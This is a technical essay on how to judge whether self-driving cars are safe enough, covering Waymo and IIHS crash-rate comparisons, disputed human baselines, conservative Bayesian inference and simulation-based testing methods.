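Waymo's self-driving cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent, with about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58.

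The human figures come from police records and mileage statistics for the same areas. Waymo leaves out motorways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate because people fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes. This last correction is open to question because, as Waymo acknowledges, reporting may differ between cities. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. The airbag figures have no such correction.

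A company has an interest in results like these. The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 64 crash involvements in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

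### Crash counts also need translation

The number 64 took a lot of work to produce because companies and police count different events. Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report any physical contact, including a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. Drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it causes an injury or more than about $1,000 of damage, and more than half of all crashes go unreported.

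Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 reports that companies had sent to the federal road safety agency. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded events off public roads, events that were not really crashes, events in which a person had been driving, and two events with no usable description, which left 736 crash involvements. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the cases on which they disagreed.

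They judged 80 of the 736 to be police-reportable and another 79 to be possibly so, together 22% of the total. The result depends heavily on this judgement, since including the possible cases nearly doubles the count. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage.

| Crash involvements counted for driverless Waymo cars | Number | Per million miles | Compared with 4.06 for human drivers |
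| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All that remained after the exclusions | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Police-reportable or possibly so | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Police-reportable only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Depending on the comparison used, the same cars on the same miles look much worse or much better than human drivers. The top row is clearly unfair, since it compares every scrape by one group with only the reported crashes of the other. But rejecting it requires a further claim about which events correspond, and the evidence for that claim came from three people reading short and partly censored descriptions. Field data are subject to the same undercutting defeater as a benchmark that counts harmless errors.

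Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the reports. They found such signs in 68% of the crashes they had called reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest. They conclude that their count is probably too high. The totals don't clearly support that, because the percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement and their count was only 159, although police may attend a crash without filing a report. If Waymo's count rose by the same proportion, its rate would still be about 64% below that of human drivers.

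Comparing the two analyses shows the same sensitivity. Both find just over 80% fewer injury crashes for Waymo than for human drivers, but from very different rates. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues reports 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, while Waymo's analysis reports 0.67 and 3.77. Waymo counts every alleged injury in its own crashes and raises the human rate to allow for underreporting, while the IIHS study does neither. The IIHS study's San Francisco area also includes Oakland and other places where Waymo did not then operate, and its human injury rate there is 1.27, against 6.71 in Waymo's analysis.

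The ratio of Waymo's injury crash rate to that of human drivers is therefore better established than either rate. A claim of "at most 0.5 injury crashes per million miles" would be true by one estimate and false by the other, but a claim of "at least 70% fewer than human drivers in the same area" fits both.

A crash rate can count either crashes or the vehicles involved in them. Waymo points out that American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That makes 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own vehicles that crash, so only the second figure is a fair comparison. Using the first would make the company look almost twice as bad as it is.

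### What the miles show about deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but they are not enough for a proof, because the calculation requires those miles to be free of deaths and uses a human death rate for all American roads, including motorways and country roads. Waymo says it has not driven enough to reach a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately.

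In the areas covered by the IIHS data, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 involvements over 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet with the human rate would also have had none about a third of the time, so Waymo's record is very little evidence that its rate is lower.

Over 271 million miles, the same rate would give about six involvements. If a fleet had none, that would be strong evidence of a lower rate, since the chance of this at the human rate is about 0.2%. The chance of no more than one is about 2%, and of no more than two about 6%, so the result would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the fleet had no more than one. This calculation is rough because the IIHS areas and years do not match all of Waymo's miles, but it shows that a single disputed crash could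 decide whether the result is significant.

Miller (2026) describes one such crash in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* In January 2025, a driver in San Francisco going 98 mph hit a line of cars waiting at a red light, killing a person in one of them. That car then bumped an empty Waymo. The crash makes up a third of the statistical case in a report that found Waymo more dangerous than New York's professional ride-hail drivers. Counting it is consistent if the human figures also include drivers whose stationary cars were hit, but the crash is not evidence about whether Waymo's software drives dangerously.

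Supporters of the strict view can reply that injuries are common enough to measure, and that a vehicle that injures far fewer people will probably kill fewer too. This is plausible, especially as Waymo's reduction is larger for serious injuries than for minor ones. But it assumes a link between injuries and deaths, and counting real failures was appealing because it required no such assumption. Waymo also relies on simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

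A stricter option is to claim only what the miles driven in real operation support. A safety case could then state a rate for injuries and make no claim about the rate of deaths. That would be honest, but a regulator would still have to judge the risk of death without a proven figure.

### Proof that comes after the public has taken the risk

Miles driven in service cannot justify the decision to put a vehicle into service, because they come after it. Kalra and Paddock thought it impossible to drive enough miles before release to prove a low rate of deaths or injuries. Testing with a safety driver would protect the public, but the tests would again differ from real operation because a human could intervene.

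One answer is to release vehicles gradually. A vehicle ten times as deadly as the average human driver would cause its first death after about 9 million miles, on average. If it also injured people ten times as often, the first reported injury would come after about 130,000 miles. A small fleet would therefore expose a very dangerous design long before it had driven 275 million miles, but would take much longer to expose one that was only slightly worse than human drivers. This approach fits Kalra and Paddock's recommendation of pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as results come in.

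Another answer is that people would have driven many of those miles anyway, and would have killed and injured others. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing slightly safer vehicles early prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones. That argument assumes the vehicles are at least slightly safer than human drivers, which nobody has proved by the day of release.

Waymo does not follow the strict view. It says it uses a safety case and a set of tests to decide whether a new version is ready for release, and later uses crash statistics to check this process. So even the company with the most driverless miles needs evidence other than real operation when it first decides to release a version. Gradual release limits the harm from a wrong decision, but it cannot prove beforehand that the version is reliable.

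### Disputed human baselines

"Safer than a human driver" depends on which drivers are meant. The average includes people who drive drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it does not make a vehicle "safe". A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. The average has also improved over time, with American road deaths falling from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicles.

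Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, is a prominent critic of the robotaxi comparisons. He considers Waymo's claims overstated and expects that it will be years before anyone knows the net effect on safety at scale. In 2026 he criticised the weak human baselines, especially those from the pandemic years, and pointed to the many miles that robotaxis drive empty. He also objected that studies leave out the danger a vehicle creates for others when it stops or brakes for no reason.

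Some of these points have partial answers. Teoh and colleagues repeated their analysis without 2021, and the overall result did not change. They agree that empty cars lower the injury rate, since 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a car with nobody in it. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. Newer cars do not explain the gap either. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims over about 25 million miles in which it had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

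The point about sudden stops is harder to answer. Waymo counts a crash if another car runs into its stopped vehicle, but not if two other cars collide behind it without touching it, because police records do not list untouched vehicles for human drivers either. The rule treats robotaxis and human drivers alike, but it would miss a real difference if robotaxis stop unexpectedly more often than people do. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* adds that lower rates of severe harm are only "a starting point for safety", and mentions blocked fire engines as a problem those rates leave out.

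For injuries, the disputes over baselines are more about the size of the benefit than about whether there is one. The human injury rate in Waymo's analysis would have to be 5.6 times too high for the difference to disappear, and none of the corrections above is nearly that large. IIHS president David Harkey, quoted in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". For deaths, a much smaller change to the baseline could reverse the conclusion.

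Koopman also argues that Waymo's results, even if correct, would not apply to other companies, and Teoh and colleagues agree that they may not. Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that were or may have been police-reportable, but it did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

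## The view that laboratory evidence and real operation can be joined by cautious Bayesian inference

The zero-failure rule takes no account of what is already known about a new vehicle. The vehicle's engineers may have tested the software for years and added a separate emergency stop, but none of that reduces the 275 million miles required. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which sets a cautious starting belief from the earlier evidence and updates it with each mile of real operation. One of the colleagues is Lorenzo Strigini, who co-wrote the 1993 paper on the limits of testing.

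### A starting belief in two numbers

Bayesian inference begins with a prior, which describes what an assessor believes before seeing the data. A complete prior gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify one. Analysts often pick a mathematically convenient curve instead. This does little harm when there are plenty of data, but when a vehicle has had few failures or none, the shape of the curve can determine the result.

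CBI needs much less from the assessor. The main inputs are an engineering goal ε, which is the failure probability the developers aimed for, and the assessor's confidence θ that they achieved it. An assessor might say, for example, "I am 90% confident that this vehicle fails at most once in a million miles." Infinitely many prior distributions are consistent with that statement. CBI finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the safety claim after the data are taken into account, and reports that confidence.

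Zhao and colleagues suggest several sources for θ. One is how many of the similar systems that passed the same kind of verification turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Simulated driving without failures can raise θ. They are most hopeful about simple safety subsystems, such as one that only brings the vehicle to a safe stop, because engineers may be able to build these without machine learning and verify them by conventional methods.

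### The worst case after a run without failures

Suppose the safety claim is that the vehicle's probability of failure per mile is at most p, where p is larger than ε, and the vehicle has driven n miles without a failure. If its true probability of failure per mile is x, and failures on different miles are independent, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − x)^n.

The assessor believes with probability θ that x is at most ε. Within that range, the clean run is least likely for a vehicle with x equal to ε, so the worst case puts all of θ at ε.

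The remaining share, 1 − θ, can lie anywhere above ε. It does most damage to the claim if it lies just above p, where the claim is false but a clean run is as likely as it can be for an unsafe vehicle. Bayes' rule then gives the lowest confidence in the claim that is consistent with the prior:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

To find the distance needed for 95% confidence, we set this to 0.95 and solve for n:

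n ≈ ln[19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ] ÷ (p − ε)

The 19 appears because 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. If the claim is at most one failure in 100,000 miles (p) and the engineering goal is one in a million (ε), then p − ε is 0.000009. The classical zero-failure rule requires about 300,000 miles for this claim.

| Prior confidence θ in the engineering goal | Failure-free miles needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
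| --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 838,000 |
| 0.1 | 571,000 |
| 0.5 | 327,000 |
| 0.8 | 173,000 |
| 0.9 | 83,000 |
| 0.95 | 0 |

A weaker prior means that more clean miles are needed. An assessor with θ = 0.9 starts at odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the vehicle, and the clean run only has to multiply those odds by 2.1 to reach 19 to 1. An assessor with θ = 0.1 starts at 1 to 9, so the run has to multiply the odds by 171. The required mileage matches that of the classical rule when θ is about 0.56.

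The same formula produces the reduction from 275 million miles to 69 million for road deaths, assuming 90% prior confidence that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers. With 10% confidence, Zhao and colleagues get 476 million miles.

The saving also shrinks as the claim approaches the engineering goal. In the example with θ = 0.9, CBI needs more driving than the classical rule whenever p is below about 1.3 times ε. For a claim stricter than ε, no amount of driving is enough, because the assessor has stated no belief that would support it.

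### Two meanings of 95% confidence

The 83,000 miles and the 300,000 miles both lead to "95% confidence", but the phrase means different things. In the classical rule, it means that a vehicle worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean run. In CBI, it means that the claim has at least a 95% probability of being true, given the prior and the run.

The classical rule and CBI can give very different levels of confidence. After 300,000 miles without a failure, the classical rule gives 95% regardless of the assessor's prior confidence, θ. CBI gives at least 99% if θ was 0.9 but guarantees only 62% if θ was 0.1. With θ = 0.9, 83,000 failure-free miles are enough to raise the assessor's confidence to 95%, but 90% came from the earlier evidence. That distance is easy to pass as a test on its own, because a vehicle exactly at the limit would have a 44% chance of completing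 it without a failure.

A safety case that reports "95% confidence" should state whether the figure is classical or comes from CBI, because a regulator could mistake one for the other. The classical figure means that an unsafe vehicle would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test, whereas the CBI figure is a probability that the vehicle is safe, given the evidence and the prior assumptions.

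### Using a neural network's robustness as the prior

Zhao and colleagues also mention formal verification of neural networks as a source of prior belief, and CBI has already appeared in safety arguments for deep learning. Such an argument has two steps, the first in the laboratory and the second in service.

A network is robust around an image if no small change to the image, such as slight dimming or a little noise, alters its output. For some networks, a verification program can prove this for every change up to a stated size. In the laboratory, engineers collect images in the proportions expected in service, check what share of the slightly changed versions of each image the network classifies correctly, and estimate a failure probability per image. They then have to allow for doubts about the estimate, which keep θ below 100%. For instance, the small changes may not resemble real fog,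 or the proportions may be wrong.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the engineers end up 70% confident that the network fails on at most one image in 1,000. In service, they want 95% confidence in the weaker claim that it fails on at most one image in 100. They need 232 independent images without a failure under the CBI formula, compared with 299 under the classical rule.

Robustness is useful here because it covers many variations that nobody photographed. But a network that mistakes a wheelchair for a bicycle rack may keep doing so when the lighting changes, so the engineers have to check that its answers are correct as well as stable. Robustness around known images is also weak evidence about objects unlike any of those in the images. The result is still a failure probability per image, so a claim about failures per mile needs the kind of linking argument that Salay and colleagues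 found missing from the Adelard template.

### When miles are not independent

The formula assumes that the outcome of one mile has no effect on the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, dropped this assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another. Outcomes are independent if this equals the ordinary failure probability, but if it is higher, failures cluster and so do successes. The assessor states a degree of belief φ that outcomes cluster.

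The worst case is then a vehicle just above the limit p whose outcomes never change, so that it fails either on every mile or on none. Such a vehicle has a clean record with probability 1 − p, whatever the distance. If φ is no larger than 1 − θ and the assessor rules out the opposite pattern, in which failures and successes tend to alternate, the lowest confidence becomes:

θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − p)^n + φ(1 − p)]

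For the driving example with θ = 0.9, even a 1% belief in clustering has a large effect in the long run.

| Failure-free miles | Confidence if miles are certainly independent | Confidence with a 1% belief in clustering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 83,000 | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| 500,000 | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| 2 million | almost 100% | 92.4% |
| 5 million | almost 100% | 37.8% |

A vehicle that exactly met its engineering goal would have failed five times on average by five million miles. A record that long with no failures would be surprising even for a good vehicle, and in the worst case the best remaining explanation is an unsafe vehicle whose outcomes cluster. The conditions may have been easy, as with Salako and Muhammad's error-free classifier. Salako and Zhao also suggest that the procedure for detecting failures may have missed some.

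Because the assessor has set no limit on how strong the clustering might be, the calculation allows a car to have the same outcome on every mile forever, which nobody expects. Data on how long failures persist could supply a limit. Without these data, the size of the effect depends heavily on the case. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 tests without a failure supported a bound of 0.000047 on the probability of failure per test, with 99% confidence, if the tests were independent. If the assessor gave clustering a probability of 0.35%, the bound was 0.1, more than 2,000 times weaker.

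The assumption of independence matters much less for short runs and strong priors. With the 1% doubt, the driving example needs about 101,000 miles instead of 83,000. Confidence also does not fall to zero if the software might be free of faults, as Salako and Zhao suppose for a simple nuclear protection system. They rule out fault-free software for vehicles that depend on machine learning. A few failures can help such a vehicle, because they show that its outcomes are not all the same. Confidence can then eventually approach 100%, though only after much more driving.

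### What a single failure does

Under independence, a failure greatly increases the mileage needed to support a claim. To claim at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 3.9 billion miles with θ = 0.9, compared with 1.15 billion under a prior that treats every failure probability as equally likely.

The difference comes from a third input, the lowest failure probability that any vehicle could achieve. Zhao and colleagues set it at 10^-15 deaths per mile, because a tyre can burst on a motorway however good the software is. This limit has no effect until a death occurs. After a death, the worst case moves the share θ from ε down to the limit. A vehicle that close to perfect would almost never have had the crash, so the death counts heavily against the belief that the vehicle is good.

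Even this pessimistic treatment can be too optimistic, because it counts failures without distinguishing between kinds. In Salako and Muhammad's example, an assessor starts out 90% confident that a safety monitor fails at most 1.09 times in ten billion classifications. A long run of successes raises confidence in a slightly looser bound to 95%. The monitor then fails once, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger.

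The number of further successes needed to restore the 95% depends on what the log records and what the assessor can say about the best possible monitor. These figures are for a first run of about 900 billion successes.

| What the log records | If the assessor has a lower limit only for the total failure probability | If the assessor has a lower limit for each type of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
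| Only that a failure occurred | Roughly 10 billion more successes | Roughly 10 billion more successes |
| The type of failure | No number is enough | Roughly 10 trillion more successes |

Suppose the failure was a missed danger. An assessor who has a lower limit only for the total cannot exclude the possibility that a good monitor raises false alarms but never misses a danger. The observed failure has zero probability for that monitor, so Bayes' rule reduces the assessor's belief in such a monitor to zero, and no number of later successes can raise it again.

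If the log omits the type of failure, the failure could have been a false alarm from the same monitor, so it doesn't rule out the belief. The assessor with the less detailed log therefore reaches the more optimistic conclusion, while believing that the method is conservative.

Setting a lower limit for each type changes the answer from "never" to 10 trillion successes, because even a good monitor could then miss a danger. Salako and Muhammad use 10^-15 for each. Nobody can measure so small a probability, but they point out that the assessor only has to argue that real classifiers do no better. Tests of pedestrian detectors have consistently found errors at far higher rates. The exact limit matters less than having one, since raising it a thousandfold would still leave a requirement of more than 5 trillion successes.

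When a log doesn't record the type of every failure, they calculate the confidence for each possible combination of types and use the lowest result. With two unlabelled failures, the combinations are two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each. This is cautious because the confidence from an unlabelled log is a weighted average of the confidences from the possible labelled logs, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. However, an assessor without a limit for each type will get zero confidence. Recording the type of each failure is better, although the calculations assume that every label is correct.

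Zhao and colleagues had already warned of a related mistake. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound is different from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate, so an analyst who uses either prior to answer the other question gets an answer that is too optimistic. In CBI, a prior is conservative only for a particular question, set of data and model of how failures occur.

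### Popov's comparison with a more detailed model

Peter Popov, of the same research centre as Salako, argues that a single failure probability per mile is the wrong starting point. In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (2025), he compares this approach with a model that has a separate accident probability for each of five operating conditions, such as different kinds of road and weather. His model also estimates from experience how often each condition occurs.

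In Popov's invented example, five vehicles drive 500 miles in total without an accident. The prior puts 10% of the miles in the most dangerous condition, but the vehicles encounter it so often that the estimate rises to about 23%. The estimated accident probability falls in all five conditions. Even so, Popov's figures imply that the overall average rises from about 2.3 to about 2.5 accidents per thousand miles, because more of the driving is now estimated to be in the most dangerous condition, an effect that a model with a single accident rate cannot represent.

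| Claimed limit on accidents per mile | Confidence before the 500 miles | Popov's detailed model | Single rate, complete prior | CBI, as published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 2.8% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| 0.002 | 41.2% | 36.1% | 56.0% | 53.6% |
| 0.003 | 82.1% | 76.3% | 91.2% | 92.6% |

CBI is more optimistic than the detailed model in every row, but its 92.6% in the bottom row should be impossible. CBI gives the worst case over all priors that fit the stated belief, and one of those priors gives only 91.2%. The published CBI figures for 0.002 and 0.003 match the formula only if the 41.2% and 82.1% beliefs apply to a limit of 0.001, for which the prior gives just 2.8%. If each belief applies to its own limit, CBI gives 41.2% and 82.1%. These are still higher than the detailed model's results, so Popov's main finding holds, but the gaps are much smaller.

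Salako and Muhammad accept the finding but reject the conclusion that CBI has failed. CBI is guaranteed to be conservative only relative to other priors applied to the same data and the same model of failures, and Popov's model uses additional data about operating conditions. Salako and Muhammad expect CBI to be conservative again if it includes those conditions, by the same logic as their remedy for failure types. Both sides would then want manufacturers to log operating conditions as well as miles.

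Popov also argues that CBI lowers confidence too much after accidents. When two of the 500 miles have accidents, the detailed model gives 33.6% confidence in the limit of 0.002, while CBI gives about 0.003%. In his keynote talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), he calls the method too "brittle" for practical use. Much of this sensitivity comes from the lower limit on the accident probability, which he set at 0.00001 per mile. If the assessor could defend raising it to 0.0005, CBI would give about 6%. That is still very cautious, but some 1,800 times higher, so an assessor who expects accidents should spend as much effort on this lower limit as on θ.

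The detailed model needs a complete prior for each condition, which is the burden that CBI was meant to remove. It also treats the conditions as unrelated, so an accident in rain has no effect on beliefs about driving at night, even if the same software fault could cause accidents in both conditions. Popov acknowledges that this is a strong assumption. A single-rate model instead treats every mile as equally informative about all conditions.

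### The dispute over where θ comes from

CBI needs a θ expressed per mile, but most laboratory evidence comes in other units. An expert has to decide that a recall of 0.87 per image, a 98% pass rate in simulated scenarios and a satisfactory design review together justify 90% confidence in at most one failure per million miles. CBI has no formula for this, so the number the expert chooses is still subject to all the mismatches between environments. Bloomfield and colleagues found no general method for this step, and their template would require a side claim to justify it.

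The choice of θ matters most when CBI saves the most driving. In the example, raising θ from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the required distance from 173,000 miles to none. The assessor also needs a strong belief about a stricter target than the one in the claim. To save 206 million miles when showing that a vehicle is as safe as human drivers, the assessor has to be 90% sure beforehand that it is a hundred times safer. A 90% belief that it is only as safe as human drivers would not be enough, because in the worst case failure-free driving could never raise that belief.

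Defenders of CBI reply that the judgement is unavoidable. A company that puts a vehicle on public roads has already decided that it is probably safe enough, and using CBI requires the company to state that belief in a form that others can challenge. Salako and Muhammad add that established methods exist for obtaining such numbers. Interviewers can present experts with possible test outcomes and ask how surprising each would be. US nuclear risk assessments used formal interviews of this type where data were scarce. The aim is to make the judgement open and repeatable, since there is no objectively correct θ.

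They also recommend repeating the calculation with every value of θ that a reasonable assessor might defend. If the conclusion stays the same, the exact value does not matter. This works well with plenty of miles. In the example, after 838,000 failure-free miles, every assessor who started with a θ of at least 0.01 would have at least 95% confidence, assuming independence, but that is nearly three times the classical distance. With fewer miles, the result depends on whose θ we use, and a manufacturer has an interest in a high one. For road deaths, satisfying the same range of assessors would take about 700 million miles without a death, so for now any reduction in the required distance rests on judgement.

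Data could replace some of the judgement in choosing the prior. Zhao and colleagues consider deriving it from the trend in a vehicle's past disengagements, using statistical models that forecast how software improves. They note that analysts would first have to remove unnecessary disengagements from the logs and add dangerous situations that the driver missed. Analysts would also have to show that when such a model is 99% confident, it is right about 99% of the time, which researchers have rarely checked. Since any software update can make a vehicle worse, a good trend is weak evidence about the latest version. Popov's keynote lists combining evidence from real driving, test tracks and simulators in one calculation as work in progress.

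The prior is easiest to defend when it depends least on measures of a different kind, such as recall or pass rates. For a simple emergency stop that engineers have verified by conventional means, assessors can instead base θ on the record of similar devices. But Zhao and colleagues note that the device's chance of working still depends on which failures of the machine-learned software it has to handle, and these change as the software changes. An emergency stop that relies on the same camera as the rest of the vehicle would also fail to protect a pedestrian whom the camera never detects.

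## The view that simulation can be corrected with a small number of real tests

With conservative Bayesian inference, an expert has to judge how much laboratory evidence is worth in failures per mile. Supporters of simulation would rather measure it. They run the same situations in the simulator and in reality, then use the differences between the results to correct a much larger number of simulated results. A simulated test costs little and cannot hurt anyone, so a company can run millions. But engineers first have to convert failures per simulated situation to failures per mile.

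### Reweighting by how often each situation occurs

A rate per mile is a sum over situations:

failures per mile = sum of (encounters per mile × chance of failure per encounter)

Suppose the delivery vehicle meets pedestrians in three situations. The figures are invented.

| Situation | Encounters per 1,000 miles | Chance of failure per encounter | Failures per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
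| Pedestrian crosses by day | 395 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.4 |
| Pedestrian crosses at night | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.0 |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 5.0 |
| All | 500 | | 6.4 |

Pedestrians who step out make up 1% of the encounters and 78% of the failures. If they actually step out ten times per 1,000 miles instead of five, the total rises to 11.4 failures per million miles with the same vehicle. Simulation can estimate how likely the vehicle is to fail in each situation (the table's third column), but observers have to measure how often each situation occurs (the second column) on real streets, and the rarest situations are the hardest to count.

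### Importance sampling

If engineers simulate 100,000 encounters in these proportions, about 1,000 of them will be step-outs, and probably only one of those will end in a failure. One failure is too few for a good estimate. With importance sampling, engineers test hard situations more often than they occur and then give each result a weight:

weight = share of encounters in service ÷ share of encounters in the test

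If half of the 100,000 encounters are step-outs, about 50 will end in a failure. Each has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, so together they count as one failure. The estimate is the same as before, but it comes from 50 failures instead of one, so chance has much less effect on it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, apply this to whole streams of simulated traffic. At each moment, their software finds the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. The weight for a run is the product of the ratios at every step, so a crash that needed several unlikely manoeuvres gets a very small weight.

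The accuracy of the result depends on the model of ordinary traffic used to calculate the weights. Liu and colleagues built theirs from recordings of real driving, which contain hardly any crashes. They therefore gave each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, and adjusted the chances of such errors until the mix of crash types resembled real statistics. They call the resulting crash rate unbiased, which is true relative to this traffic model, but weighting cannot correct for mistakes real drivers make that the model leaves out.

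*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulation and test-track results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The system crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The quality of the traffic model hardly matters for a system this unsafe, because even a tenfold error would leave it 100 times worse than human drivers. It would matter a great deal for a system close to the human rate.

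Importance sampling therefore needs more information from the operational profile than a simple table of situations does. Engineers need to know how likely each test case is in service, and they must include every kind of case that could end in a failure. Cases that are common in service but rare in the test also get very large weights, so a single failure among them can dominate the result. Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* that the added variation can cancel the whole benefit of the extra data.

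A search for failures also concentrates on hard cases, but it does not estimate how often failures occur. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving lorry. The tests simulated a car cutting in front of the lorry and added random errors to the lorry's estimate of the car's position. In 2,000 ordinary simulations the lorry never hit the car. A search that learned which errors cause collisions produced a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. A different search, which favoured more likely errors, produced a collision in 3.1% of 300 runs.

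Neither percentage is a crash rate, because the searches selected which sensor errors to simulate. If real sensor errors are no worse than the assumed ones, the 2,000 collision-free runs show with 95% confidence that the crash rate is at most 3 ÷ 2,000 = 0.15% per cut-in. The searches are useful for finding faults to repair. Warner and colleagues attribute five of the second search's nine collisions to the planner and consider the other four physically unavoidable.

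### Stopping rules and remaining risk in scenario testing

Most companies test vehicles in scenarios, which are staged situations that engineers choose because they are difficult. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, including Popov and Strigini, argue that this practice lacks a rule for when to stop and an estimate of the remaining risk. Engineers often stop when they have covered a planned list of scenarios, but covering the whole list does not show how often the vehicle will crash.

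One proposal is to measure the probability of failure per scenario, for scenarios drawn at random from those that occur in service. Testing could then stop when this probability is low enough for the assessors. Engineers can use scenario tests in the estimate, through the same reweighting sum as before, if they know how often each type of scenario occurs. But a company's description of where its vehicle may drive usually lists the permitted conditions without their frequencies.

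Zhao and colleagues also question whether difficult scenarios are always the best way to find faults. Suppose a vehicle has one fault, which affects only one of 100 types of scenario, and engineers test each type equally often. If the affected type makes up 0.1% of real driving, the scenario tests include it ten times as often as random driving would. If it makes up 10%, random driving includes it ten times as often as the scenario tests do and will probably find the fault sooner.

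The faults also differ in how often they cause failures. A study of large IBM systems, which Zhao and colleagues cite, found that more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Engineers could repair many such faults without making the system noticeably safer.

The same paper sketches a way to check a simulator against reality. In its invented example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios, a rate of 0.034, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, a rate of 0.0225. The engineers want 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than 0.02, but they get only 83%. Doubling the number of simulations raises this to 91%. After improving the simulator, they barely reach 95%, so they run 50,000 simulations and get a rate of 0.0283, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0269 to 0.0298.

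That narrow interval describes the simulator. The rate in the real tests, 0.034, lies outside it, and the check would pass with a real rate as high as about 0.048. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 real tests, and more simulation cannot reduce it if engineers compare only the two overall rates.

### Paired tests

A paired test runs the same situation in simulation and in reality. A difficult situation tends to give a poor result in both, so subtracting one result from the other removes much of the variation between situations. What remains is mostly the reality gap, the difference between what happens in the simulator and in reality.

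The simplest way to use the pairs comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, who wanted to supplement small scientific datasets with predictions from machine learning. Their method makes no assumptions about how the predictions arise, so a simulator can supply them:

corrected estimate = average of the extra simulations + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

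Suppose the delivery vehicle stops for a pedestrian in 100 staged crossings, and engineers repeat each crossing in the simulator. The vehicle stops 2.9 metres from the pedestrian on average in reality and 3.2 metres in simulation, so the average difference is −0.3 metres. In 2,000 further simulated crossings, the average is 3.0 metres. The corrected estimate is:

3.0 + (−0.3) = 2.7 metres

The corrected estimate is lower than the real average of 2.9 metres because the 100 staged crossings were slightly easier than usual. The simulator gave an average of 3.2 metres for them and 3.0 metres for the larger set. A constant error in the simulator does not affect the estimate, because subtracting one simulated average from the other removes it.

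The method of control variates is more general. It adjusts the real average by a fraction β of the amount by which the paired situations were unusual:

estimate = real average − β × (simulated average over the pairs − average of the extra simulations)

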